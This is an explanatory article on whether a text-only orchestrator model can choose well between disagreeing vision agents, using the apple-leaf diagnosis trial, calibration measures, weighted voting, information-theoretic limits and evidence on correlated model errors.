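# Can a text-only model judge between vision agents that disagree?

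## How a text-only model comes to judge between vision agents

Some AI systems send the same image to several models, called vision agents, and leave the final answer to a text-only model, called the orchestrator. The orchestrator's only information about the image is what the agents write. Researchers have built such systems since at least 2023, for plant disease, medical images and general questions about pictures. The orchestrator usually has little to add when the agents agree, but when they disagree it has to choose between their answers.

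### Two diagnoses of one leaf

A grower photographs a spotted apple leaf. Two vision agents receive the photograph with the same instructions to choose one of four categories (black rot, healthy, rust or scab), give a reason, and state a confidence between 0 and 1.

Agent A returns scab with 0.90 confidence and this explanation: "The upper surface carries olive-brown spots with feathery edges. Spots of this colour and outline are typical of apple scab." Agent B returns rust with 0.80 confidence and this explanation: "Small orange-yellow spots with reddish rims dot the blade. This pattern matches cedar apple rust." The leaf in fact has rust.

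The orchestrator receives the question, the four categories and the two reports. It can check each explanation against general knowledge of plant disease, and both are consistent with it, since scab does produce olive-brown spots with feathery edges and rust does produce orange ones. It can look for contradictions within each report, but will find none. It can compare the two confidences, which favour scab. It can also notice that the agents describe the same spots in different colours, so at least one of them is wrong about the leaf. This is the best clue available, but the orchestrator can't follow it up because it can't see the photograph. A person looking at the leaf could check the colour at a glance. An orchestrator that goes by the higher confidence answers scab and writes a plausible justification.

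It also lacks the agents' track records, unless somebody supplies them. If agent A regularly mistakes rust for scab, its report won't show it.

Real systems produce disagreements much like this one. In *Agentic AI with Orchestrator-Agent Trust* (2025), Roumeliotis, Sapkota and colleagues describe an apple-leaf system they built with the same four categories. Its orchestrator was less accurate than the better of its two agents. One log in the paper shows Qwen-2.5-VL returning scab and GPT-4o returning rust, each with one sentence about spots and a confidence of 0.85, so the orchestrator could not even choose the more confident agent.

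### What an agent's report contains

Most vision agents are vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text as input and write text. A language model works on tokens, which are pieces of text from a fixed set of roughly 100,000, and generates its output one token at a time. The usual way to add vision, as *MadAgents* (2026) describes it, is to use a second network that turns the image into image tokens and mixes them with the text. *Can Agents Distinguish Visually Hard-to-Separate Diseases in a Zero-Shot Setting?* (Zhao, Hauke and colleagues, 2026) uses the loose term "agent" for any system that receives observations and acts towards a goal, and a vision agent acts by producing a report.

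In the apple-leaf system, the report has three fields, in this order: category, reason, confidence. The order matters because an agent generates text one token at a time. Unless it reasoned first in text that the report leaves out, it commits to "scab" before it describes the spots, and its explanation then supports a choice it has already made. *Learning When to Collaborate* (2026), a medical system, has the agent write its reason first, then the word CERTAIN or UNCERTAIN, then the answer.

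Reported confidence is also just text. The agent writes "0.90" the same way it writes "scab", and the number doesn't have to match any probability inside the network or how often the agent has been right before.

Reports vary a good deal between systems. The early system Cola, which Chen, Li and colleagues presented in *Large Language Models are Visual Reasoning Coordinators* (2023), passed on a caption and an answer from each VLM, but not its confidence. In *Seeing Before Agreeing* (2026), each agent adds one specific visual claim and the coordinates of a box around the part of the image that supports it. The other agents in that system look at the image again and can check the box, but a text-only model would have to take the coordinates on trust.

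"Orchestrator" has a wider meaning elsewhere. In *ODSA* (2026), it is a model that directs others and never attempts the problem itself, so a worker always writes the final answer. The apple-leaf orchestrator only reads the reports and returns a category, but its prompt does not forbid a category that neither agent proposed.

A judge is any model or person that rules on answers. *Debating for Better Reasoning* (Adhikari and Lapata, 2025) calls a judge "sighted" if it receives the image and "blind" if it does not.

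### Why builders leave the image out

Builders have several reasons for withholding the image from the judge, even though it is the one piece of evidence that could settle the disagreement and many current models could accept it as input.

One reason to use a text-only judge is that language models may reason better. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mediator-Guided Multi-Agent Collaboration among Open-Source Models for Medical Decision-Making*, hold that VLMs follow instructions and reflect on their own output less well than language models of similar size. Their medical system, MedOrch, therefore puts a language model in charge of a panel of VLMs. Some independent evidence also suggests that adding vision to a language model can make it worse at text tasks. In *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026), the VLM LLaVA did worse than Vicuna, the language model it is built on, when both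 answered the same text-only questions. Both models are old, so this result doesn't show how large the gap is in newer ones. The same experiments found that VLMs were overconfident when the image was missing, which is a reason not to use a VLM as a judge that can't see the image.

Cost comes up almost as often. *SeeingEye* (Zhang, Liu et al., 2025) describes text-only reasoners as widely adopted and cheap to run, and pairs one of 8 billion parameters with a VLM of 3 billion. *Be My Eyes* (Huang, Zhang et al., 2025) notes that only the small vision model needs training for a new kind of input, while the large language model keeps its knowledge and reasoning intact. It adds that either model can be replaced with a better one without changing the other. *Cola* makes a more practical version of this argument. Ordinary methods of combining models use their weights or numerical predictions, which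 are hard or impossible to get when a company offers a model only through an online interface, whereas the model's text output is always available.

Roumeliotis and colleagues give two further reasons. Written justifications leave a record that a person can audit, and an orchestrator that could see the leaf would form its own opinion of it, which could bias its ruling on the agents. However, that opinion would also be evidence about the leaf. They concede that an orchestrator with vision might do better.

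Adhikari and Lapata study debate, in which two expert models argue and a less capable judge decides between them. Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. They deliberately use a judge that cannot see the image, to stand in for an overseer who lacks the experts' knowledge. The judge receives the question, the transcript of the debate and each expert's description of the image.

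These reasons carry different weight in the leaf case. *SeeingEye* and *Be My Eyes* each have a single vision model, so there are no conflicting reports, and the language model can go back and ask for more detail. Their argument is about reasoning well from an agreed description. The two leaf agents disagree about the colour of some spots, and a language model that reasons better about their reports is no closer to knowing that colour.

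Some builders have drawn that conclusion. Zhao and colleagues ran the same judge, Gemini-3-Flash, with and without the image on 509 photographs of skin lesions, after two agents had argued for opposite diagnoses. The judge was right on 77.6% of them with the image and 73.9% without, and Zhao and colleagues call access to the image essential. Both figures beat the 66.5% that the model reached alone in a single pass, so the judge was still useful without the image. The apple-leaf group also changed course within about a year. In *Fusing Perceptual Vision Experts with Multimodal LLMs for Explainable Plant Disease Diagnosis*, Sapkota, Roumeliotis and colleagues (2026) give the arbitrating model the leaf image along with the classifiers' outputs.

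### How to score a judge

Whether an orchestrator counts as a success depends heavily on the comparison. Suppose agents A and B have diagnosed 100 leaves, each with one confirmed condition, with these results:

| Outcome | Leaves |
|---|---|
| Same answer, right | 50 |
| Same answer, wrong | 10 |
| Different answers, B right | 22 |
| Different answers, A right | 10 |
| Different answers, neither right | 8 |

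Accuracy on all items is 60% for A and 72% for B. The disagreement set is the 40 leaves on which the answers differ, or in symbols

$$D = \{x : y_A(x) \neq y_B(x)\},$$

where $y_A(x)$ is A's answer on leaf $x$. On those 40 leaves A is right 25% of the time and B 55%.

The best-agent baseline is the accuracy of always following B, 72%. The ideal selector picks the right answer whenever either agent gave it, and it scores 50 + 22 + 10, or 82%. No judge that chooses between the two answers can do better. A judge free to give a third answer could in principle pass 82%, but in the experiments of Sapkota and colleagues, models that overruled both classifiers were right only 0% to 17.6% of the time, even though they had access to the image. The remaining comparison, majority vote, takes the answer most agents give. It needs at least three agents, because with two every disagreement is a tie.

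Suppose an orchestrator picks correctly on 18 of the 40 disputed leaves and keeps the agreed answers. Its accuracy is 68%, two points above the average of the two agents. Flipping a coin on each disputed leaf would match that 66% average in expectation, with 16 correct picks. For any number of agents, choosing one at random gives their mean accuracy in expectation, so a builder who reports an improvement over the average agent has only shown that the orchestrator beats a judge that reads nothing. Always following B also requires no reading, and it beats this orchestrator by four points.

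Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, take names for the two standards from research on human groups. A team shows weak synergy if it beats its average member and strong synergy if it matches or beats its best member. They measure how far a team falls short of its best member as a share of that member's score. For the invented orchestrator, the shortfall is (72 − 68)/72, or 5.6%. Their teams of language models, which discussed text questions and then voted, fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%.

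Whether a judge appears to help can depend on what it is compared with. In the MedOrch experiments, a plain judge working over three VLMs averaged 62.2% on four medical benchmarks, which is 2.1 points above the mean of the three VLMs and 2.1 points below the best of them.

The best-agent baseline has one unfair advantage, because identifying the best agent requires images with confirmed answers. A builder entering a new field may have none, and may then care whether the orchestrator does better than choosing an agent blindly. Where such images exist, as they do in every published trial, comparing the orchestrator with the best agent is a stronger test and takes no extra work to report.

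When disputes are rare, accuracy on all items can also obscure how well or badly a judge settles them. The two classifiers of Sapkota and colleagues disagreed on 41.7% of images from a public collection. On those images, one sighted arbiter was 7.6 points more accurate than the stronger classifier, a gain of about 3.2 points over the whole collection. On their field photographs, the classifiers disagreed on as few as 1.7% of images. At that rate, the same advantage on disputed images would raise overall accuracy by 0.13 points.

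### Calibration

The orchestrator in the leaf case had two confidence scores to compare, 0.90 and 0.80. Whether the comparison is meaningful depends on calibration, which is how closely the confidence an agent reports matches the share of its answers that are right at that confidence. A well-calibrated agent is right nine times in ten when it reports 0.90.

The standard measure is expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts an agent's past answers into bins by reported confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to its size:

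$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $M$ is the number of bins, $|B_m|$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and acc and conf are the accuracy and mean confidence within the bin. Agent A's 100 leaves might divide like this:

| Mean confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
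| 0.60 | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 0.80 | 30 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 0.90 | 50 | 25 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |

The ECE is 0.25. A is underconfident in the lowest bin and overconfident in the other two. Both count as error in the formula and do not cancel.

In 2025, Roumeliotis and colleagues measured an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.293 for GPT-4o and 0.453 for Qwen-2.5-VL on 512 apple-leaf images, before any training on the task. Each ECE equals the model's mean confidence minus its accuracy (0.877 minus 0.584, and 0.945 minus 0.492), which happens only when the model is overconfident in practically every confidence bin.

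A low ECE is not enough to make a confidence score useful. If agent A reported 0.60 on every leaf and was right on 60 of 100, its ECE would be zero, but its confidence would not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

According to the table, A has been right half the time when it reports 0.90. Suppose B has been right three times in four when it reports 0.80. For the disputed leaf, these records favour rust, the correct answer, although the raw numbers favoured scab. Even so, 0.50 and 0.75 cannot both be the chance of being right about this leaf, because they add up to more than 1 and at most one of the two diagnoses is true. They measure how often the agents are right on leaves in general, and a leaf on which the agents disagree is likely to be harder than most.

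## What can be inferred from the agents' reports alone

Only experiments can show how well orchestrators choose in practice. Arithmetic and probability can partly establish how well an orchestrator must choose to be worth having, and what it could possibly learn from the reports. These answers hold for any model in that role.

### How often the judge has to be right

Sort 100 items by which agent is right: both agents on $a$ of them, only A on $b$, only B on $c$, and neither on $d$. Agent A, the better of the two, scores $a + b$. A judge that keeps shared answers and otherwise picks one of the two will be right on all the $a$ items and wrong on all the $d$ items, whatever it makes of the reports. Its choice matters only on the $b + c$ items where exactly one agent is right. If it picks correctly on a share $s$ of those, it scores $a + s(b + c)$, which beats A only if

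$$s > \frac{b}{b+c}.$$

Let $a = 40$, $b = 17$, $c = 5$ and $d = 38$. Then A scores 57 and B scores 45, close to the accuracies of the two agents in the apple-leaf trial. The threshold is 17/22, or 77%. A coin toss would score 40 + 11 = 51, six points below A. A judge that was right on 70% of the 22 items would score 55.4, still below A, though it might look competent. A perfect judge would score only 62.

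The threshold is high because B alone is right on only five items. To gain overall, even a judge that spots all five must err on fewer than five of the seventeen items that only A gets right.

The same reasoning extends to any number of agents. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) shows that the most any selector can add to the best agent is the rate at which that agent is wrong minus the rate at which all of them are wrong together. Here that is 43 − 38, or five points. When 15 models from mid-2026 answered hard multiple-choice text questions, the best one (Claude Sonnet 4.6) scored 85% and at least one model was right on 97% of the questions, which left 12 points to gain. On an easier mix of benchmarks, with 4.4 points to gain, Chen tried four routers, which are programs that read the question and choose which model to trust. The best router captured 9% of the possible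 gain, with a margin of error that included zero. Another, GPT-5-mini with a summary of each model's strengths, chose the overall best model every time. An orchestrator has more information than these routers because it also reads the answers, but the question alone is unlikely to help it much.

### Weighting the answers by track record

Suppose a judge knows each agent's answer and its overall accuracy, and nothing else. For a choice between two options, the best rule goes back to Nitzan and Paroush (1982), in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*. Shapley and Grofman (1984), in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*, state it as a weighted vote in which a voter with accuracy $p$ has weight

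$$w = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The rule assumes that the two options are equally likely beforehand and that the voters err independently. A vote for an option is $p/(1-p)$ times as likely if the option is right as if it is wrong. Because the votes are independent, these ratios multiply, and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum.

Shapley and Grofman give the example of five voters with accuracies of 0.9, 0.9, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. The best voter alone is right 90% of the time and a simple majority 87.7%, but the weighted vote reaches 92.7%. The two strong voters decide the outcome when they agree, and otherwise the majority of the three weak voters decides it. But if three voters have accuracies of 0.55, 0.60 and 0.70, the weights of the first two add up to less than the weight of the third, so the best rule is to let the third decide alone.

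With $K$ options and wrong answers spread evenly over the other $K - 1$, the weight becomes

$$w = \ln\frac{p(K-1)}{1-p}.$$

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, prove that no other way of combining the answers is more accurate on average, provided the agents' answers are independent once the truth is fixed. The result depends heavily on which number goes in as $p$. For the four leaf categories, with accuracies and mean reported confidences like those in the apple-leaf trial, the weights are:

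| Agent | True accuracy | Weight | Reported confidence | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | 1.38 | 0.874 | 3.04 |
| B | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.943 | 3.90 |

The reported confidences rank B above A, the reverse of their true accuracies. If each agent stated its mean confidence on every leaf, a judge that took the numbers at face value would follow B in every dispute and score 45. The logarithm increases B's advantage near the top of the scale, where moving from 0.95 to 0.99 adds more weight than the difference between A's true accuracy and B's. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) warns that these weights are risky when the accuracy estimates are noisy, and proposes the gentler $Kp - 1$. That narrows the gap to 2.50 for A against 2.77 for B, but B stays ahead, as it would under any formula that rises with confidence.

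The weighted vote in Ai and colleagues beats an agent only if that agent's weight is smaller than the combined weight of all the others. With two agents, the better one always has at least as much weight as the other, so the best possible rule is to follow the better agent. To beat that agent, the judge needs information about the particular item.

A text-only model can use the agents' track records, broken down by category. Suppose A answers "scab" on 80% of leaves with scab but also on 40% of leaves with rust, while B answers "rust" on 70% of leaves with rust and on only 10% of leaves with scab. If the two diseases are equally common and the agents err independently, the probability that A says scab and B says rust is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 when the leaf has rust and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 when it has scab. Rust is therefore 3.5 times as likely as scab, whichever agent is better overall. This calculation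 uses confirmed diagnoses of earlier leaves, not the agents' explanations.

### When an explanation is evidence

Explanations also bear on the particular item, and they are the main thing an orchestrator has that a weighted vote does not. Whether they help is a question of likelihood. For any feature $e$ of an explanation, such as a named symptom or a contradiction, Bayes' rule gives

$$\frac{P(\text{right}\mid e)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid e)}=\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}\times\frac{P(e\mid\text{right})}{P(e\mid\text{wrong})}.$$

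The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. If it is 1, reading the explanation should not change the judge's confidence in the agent's answer. The explanation supports the answer only if an agent that is right is more likely to write something like it than an agent that is wrong.

Suppose an agent is right 57% of the time. If it writes a coherent explanation for 95% of its right answers and 95% of its wrong ones, a coherent explanation leaves the chance that an answer is right at 57%. If it writes one for 95% of its right answers but only 80% of its wrong ones, a coherent explanation raises that chance to 61%. An incoherent explanation is then more revealing. It lowers the chance to 25%, because it accompanies 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones.

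If an agent reports that a leaf has olive-brown spots with feathery edges, the likelihood ratio depends partly on how often the agent reports such spots when the leaf has something other than scab. A judge can easily confuse this ratio with how strongly the spots themselves would indicate scab. They would indicate it quite strongly, but only if they are there. An agent that first settles on "scab" and then describes what scab usually looks like will produce the same text whether it is right or wrong, so its explanation can be botanically correct and still have a likelihood ratio of 1. Extra detail doesn't help unless it is harder for agents to supply when they are wrong. The ratio can't be determined from a single report and has to be estimated from explanations of answers already known to be right or wrong.

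The ratio also has to be large enough to outweigh the better agent's advantage. In the example with 17 items for A and 5 for B, the odds before reading the explanations are 3.4 to 1 in A's favour when exactly one agent is right. The judge should therefore switch to B only if the two explanations together are more than 3.4 times as likely when B is right as when A is right.

Suppose both agents write incoherent explanations at the rates above, and independently of each other. Switching from A to B makes sense only when A's explanation is incoherent and B's is not. This happens on 19% of the items where only B is right (0.20 × 0.95) and on 4% of those where only A is right (0.05 × 0.80), a ratio of 4.75. Per 100 items, the judge gains 0.95 and loses 0.68, so its accuracy rises only from 57% to about 57.3%, even though incoherence is four times as common in wrong explanations as in right ones.

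### What a judge without the image can still add

A more general limit comes from information theory. Let $Y$ be the true condition of the leaf, $X$ the photograph and $R$ the agents' reports. The agents learn about the leaf only through the photograph, so the three form a chain, $Y \to X \to R$, and the data processing inequality holds:

$$I(Y;R) \le I(Y;X).$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The inequality means that the reports can't contain more information about the leaf than the photograph does. It also applies to the orchestrator's reasoning. The orchestrator may use the reports better if it deliberates for longer, but it gets no new evidence about this leaf.

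Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, restate the inequality in terms of errors. Someone with the original material could generate the same messages from it and then apply the same decision rule as the reader of the messages. The lowest error achievable from the original therefore can't be higher than the lowest achievable from the messages.

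This is a comparison with an ideal reader of the photograph, and real vision agents fall well short of that. Tran and Kiela point out that a model that uses its material badly may lose to a well-designed team working from messages. *PACE* (2026) adds that their bound assumes a fixed budget of reasoning tokens and a single agent that doesn't get worse as its context grows. In Tran and Kiela's experiments on text questions, with 500 tokens for reasoning, a model working alone averaged 39% across four models and two benchmarks. A design in which several workers answered and a judge picked one answer averaged about 31%, but the workers had to share the 500 tokens, so the gap doesn't measure the judge's skill alone.

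Nor does the inequality stop a judge from beating every agent it reads. Two reports together contain at least as much information as either one:

$$I(Y;R_A,R_B) \ge \max\{I(Y;R_A),\, I(Y;R_B)\}.$$

In an example from *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026), one agent knows which of two connector types a customer ordered, and another knows which type arrived. Each reports a 50% chance that the types match, whatever it has observed, so the probabilities give no information about the answer, while the two connector types fully determine it. Chu and Shen tested a fuller version, with capacities and temperatures as well as connectors, on two Qwen3.5 models and Gemma-4-E4B. Combining the agents' probabilities gave the right answer in 44 of 60 cases, while a model that read the underlying specifications was right in all 60.

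This is a good theoretical reason to pass on explanations as well as confidence scores. If the question is whether a plug fits a socket, one vision agent may describe the plug correctly and the other the socket. A judge that takes one fact from each can then reach an answer that neither agent gave. The leaf dispute is different because the two agents contradict each other about the same spots. Chu and Shen's agents also held different facts by design and reported them accurately, whereas vision agents receive the same image and may misreport it.

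A judge can also bring knowledge that the agents lack. If one agent correctly describes orange spots with reddish rims but calls them scab, a judge that knows more plant pathology can correct the diagnosis. If the judge can ask an agent another question, the agent can look at the photograph again and $R$ grows. However, a judge may fail to use information it has. In another of Chu and Shen's tests, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model received a complete table of 1,024 entries in compressed form but answered only 22 of 25 lookups correctly. It answered all 25 correctly when allowed more reasoning.

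### Goldman's novice and two experts

The orchestrator faces what philosophers call the novice/two-expert problem. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson can justifiably trust one of two disagreeing experts over the other without becoming an expert. He lists five possible sources of evidence. An orchestrator has the first, the arguments the experts present, and whether it has the other four depends on how the builder sets up the system.

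| Goldman's source | What an orchestrator has |
|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | The explanations, without any means of checking the observations in them |
| Agreement from other experts | Nothing with two agents; with more, a count of answers |
| Appraisals by people who rate experts, including credentials | Test results or ratings, if the builder supplies them |
| The experts' interests and biases | Known leanings towards certain answers, if the builder supplies them |
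| Track records | Past accuracy, if the builder supplies it |

Goldman divides the statements in an argument into esoteric ones, whose truth the novice can't assess, and exoteric ones, whose truth the novice can. His typical novice lacks the expert's specialist knowledge. The orchestrator may have that knowledge, for example that orange spots indicate rust, but the colour of these particular spots, which any passer-by could see, is esoteric to it. Its position is closer to that of a juror hearing two eyewitnesses, a comparison Goldman also draws, than to that of a patient hearing two doctors. A juror can ask whether each witness was at the scene and how good their eyesight is. Goldman also imagines a man resting in his parked car with his eyes closed, who hears somebody describe the passing traffic and believes it until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The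 orchestrator can't look to check whether an agent has used the photograph at all.

Goldman allows that a novice who can't judge two experts' points may still infer that one knows more, if that expert rebuts every point the other makes and the other never manages a reply. Two agents that each report once, without reading each other's reports, provide no such exchange. That leaves only the manner of the reports, and Goldman distrusts quick, smooth delivery because skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can have it without the knowledge. This caution applies even more to language models, which write fluently whether they are right or wrong.

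Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best source of evidence. A novice can use them without already knowing the right answers, because a statement that is esoteric at one time can become exoteric later. Anyone can confirm an eclipse on the day, even if only a specialist could have predicted it a century earlier. Likewise, a novice can check a leaf diagnosis once there is a laboratory test result. Goldman concedes that a juror cannot collect the track records of rival witnesses. The orchestrator cannot collect the agents' records either, but its builder can measure their accuracy and easily add the figures to the prompt.

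### Errors that the agents share

Adding agents seems to offer an easy way out, since a majority can then settle the dispute. Goldman explains when it fails. If a guru's followers believe whatever he believes, hearing from them adds nothing to hearing from him. More generally, the agreement of a second expert $Y$ with a first expert $X$ on a claim $H$ is further evidence only if

$$P(Y \text{ agrees}\mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ true}) > P(Y \text{ agrees}\mid X \text{ believes } H,\ H \text{ false}).$$

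Two models with similar training data may misread the same parts of an image in the same way, even if neither has access to the other's output.

Shared errors reduce what a judge can achieve even with two agents. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use an identity that applies to any two agents with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ and a correlation $\rho$ between their errors:

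$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

In the running example, the error rates are 0.43 and 0.55. If the errors were independent, both agents would be wrong on about 24 items in 100, an ideal selector would score 76, and a judge would need to pick correctly 62% of the time to beat A. In the example, both agents are wrong on 38 items, which corresponds to an error correlation of 0.58. An ideal selector would therefore score 62, and a judge would need to pick correctly 77% of the time to beat A.

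Such a correlation is realistic for vision-language models. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, in eight families. On a benchmark of general questions about pictures, their average correlation was 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. Bugaud estimated that the 17 models were worth fewer than three independent voters. The best model scored 86.29%, a vote weighted by log-odds scored 86.70%, and an ideal selector would have scored 95.06%. On the 2.5% of questions where the best model was right but the majority was wrong, the weighted vote was always wrong.

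Studies of text questions also find that models tend to make the same mistake. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that, on average, 87% of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A vote of its 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions.

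A shared wrong answer does more harm than a dispute, because the orchestrator gets no sign that anything is wrong. If the two leaf agents gave the same answer on 60% of the items they both got wrong, matching Kim and colleagues' figure, they would share a wrong answer on about 23 of those 38 items. They would then agree on about 63 items in all, 40 of them correctly, and disagree on about 15 where neither is right. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six cases in which three separately trained vision-language models gave the same confident wrong answer while ignoring the relevant part of the image. These cases were hand-picked, so they don't indicate how common the problem is.

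A standard estimate of the number of independent votes in a panel of $n$ voters is $n/(1+(n-1)\rho)$, where $\rho$ is the average correlation between their errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.391 among nine language models judging text, which gives 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 votes. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one such item in the whole set. Pairwise correlations can also make joint failure look rarer than it is. All 67 models in Chen's pool, which included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems. This was about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from those correlations, though the figure rests on only 17 problems.

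Builders often choose agents from different families to make their errors less correlated, but the evidence on how much this helps is mixed. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low error correlations between vision-language models with different architectures on a benchmark of college-level questions. Bugaud's cross-family correlation of 0.53 is higher and comes from a larger pool. Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs of open-weight models on true and false statements, using simple classifiers to read each model's verdict from its internal activity. Pairing different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly. The two models' error rates mattered about as much as the correlation,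 so choosing a less accurate agent because it comes from another family can easily do more harm than good.

If the builder knows which agents tend to err on the same questions, the judge can allow for it. Shapley and Grofman suggested grouping correlated voters into blocs, settling on one answer within each bloc, and then weighting the blocs. Bugaud did this with model families and gained up to half a point over the ordinary weighted vote on the general picture questions. He did better with a small classifier that scores each candidate answer by how many models and families support it and how accurate those models have been. On a benchmark of questions about the objects in a scene and their relations, it scored 66.5%, against 64.3% for the best single model. The classifier uses neither the image nor any explanations. It learned from thousands of questions with known answers.

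## The apple-leaf trial, in which the orchestrator did worse than its better agent

Roumeliotis and colleagues tested three versions of their apple-leaf system, which they first published in July 2025. In all three, the text-only orchestrator was less accurate than the better of its two vision agents.

### Three configurations, one test set

The dataset has 800 photographs of apple leaves in four categories, split into 512 for training, 128 for validation and 160 for testing. The weighted and unweighted average scores match to four decimal places, which implies 40 test images per category, so random guessing would score 25%.

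The agents were GPT-4o and a compressed version of Qwen-2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The orchestrator was o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from January 2025, and it received no images. The agents' prompt asked only for a "brief reason", so the explanations were about a sentence long. In one sample report, the agent diagnosed scab from "brown spots and scarring", with a confidence of 0.95. The orchestrator's prompt presented the reports as independent responses from two specialised agents. It asked the orchestrator to compare them, point out any conflict and justify a final choice, but did not include either agent's past accuracy.

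In the first configuration, the agents worked zero-shot, without training on the task. In the second, the group fine-tuned both agents on the 512 training images. The third used the untrained agents again, but gave the orchestrator a statistical profile of each one's reliability and let the agents revise their answers after a search for similar leaves. The table shows test-set accuracy, with the number of correct answers in brackets.

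| Configuration | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-VL | Orchestrator | Orchestrator behind GPT-4o by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot agents | 56.88% (91) | 45.00% (72) | 48.13% (77) | 14 images |
| Fine-tuned agents | 98.13% (157) | 95.63% (153) | 97.50% (156) | 1 image |
| Zero-shot agents with trust profiles, image retrieval and revision | 87.50% (140) | 73.13% (117) | 85.63% (137) | 3 images |

Gaps of one and three images could easily be chance, but the gap of 14 is probably real. Both models answered the same 160 images, so the strength of the evidence depends on how many images only one of them got right, which the accuracy totals don't show. If the orchestrator alone was right on 5 images and GPT-4o alone on 19, chance would produce a split that uneven less than 1% of the time. If the numbers were 20 and 34, chance would produce it about 8% of the time.

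In that first configuration, the orchestrator also scored below the 81.5 right answers expected from settling every dispute with a coin toss. Let $q$ be the number of images that only Qwen got right. GPT-4o got 19 more images right overall, so it alone was right on $q + 19$. If the orchestrator kept the agents' shared answers and otherwise picked one of the two, it must have picked correctly on $q + 5$ of the $2q + 19$ images that exactly one agent got right, which is less than half for any $q$. If $q$ were 10, for example, it would have been right on 15 out of 39, and a coin would do that badly about one time in ten. The orchestrator's choices therefore weren't clearly worse than random, but there is no sign that they were better.

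The agents' reported confidences were misleading. At least three quarters of Qwen's zero-shot answers had a confidence of 0.95 or more, and at least three quarters of GPT-4o's had 0.90 or less, so Qwen, the weaker agent, reported higher confidence on at least half of the images. The orchestrator was also overconfident, averaging 0.917 although it was right less than half the time.

After fine-tuning, the choice between agents hardly mattered. GPT-4o got three test images wrong, Qwen seven and the orchestrator four. Roumeliotis and colleagues point out that improved agents can still share a confident wrong answer, which the orchestrator cannot detect. This could explain at most three of the orchestrator's four errors, because GPT-4o was right on at least one of those four images.

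### The trust profile

For the third configuration, the group ran both untrained agents on the 512 training images, without showing them the labels, and then compared their answers with the labels. The results gave each agent a trust profile:

| Measure | GPT-4o | Qwen-2.5-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.584 | 0.492 |
| Mean confidence when right | 0.890 | 0.950 |
| Mean confidence when wrong | 0.860 | 0.941 |
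| Correlation between confidence and being right | 0.361 | 0.126 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.293 | 0.453 |
| Overconfidence ratio | 0.416 | 0.508 |

Roumeliotis and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's confidence is more useful than Qwen's, which is almost the same whether Qwen is right or wrong. The figures support this, though the difference is small even for GPT-4o, whose mean confidence falls by 0.030 when it is wrong, compared with 0.009 for Qwen. Weighting each answer by its confidence raises GPT-4o's accuracy from 0.584 to 0.592 and Qwen's from 0.492 to 0.495.

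Two of the measures have problems. The paper defines the overconfidence ratio as the share of wrong answers among those with a confidence above 0.9:

$$\text{OCR} = \frac{\text{wrong answers with confidence above } 0.9}{\text{all answers with confidence above } 0.9}.$$

The reported values are 213/512 for GPT-4o and 260/512 for Qwen. The denominator is the whole training set, so the calculation counted every answer as highly confident. That contradicts the definition, because GPT-4o's mean confidence of 0.877 means some of its answers must have been below 0.9. A threshold lower than every reported confidence would produce these numbers. Both ratios are one minus the agent's accuracy, so they add nothing to the first row of the table. They show that GPT-4o makes fewer errors overall, but they don't support the paper's claim that it makes fewer highly confident ones.

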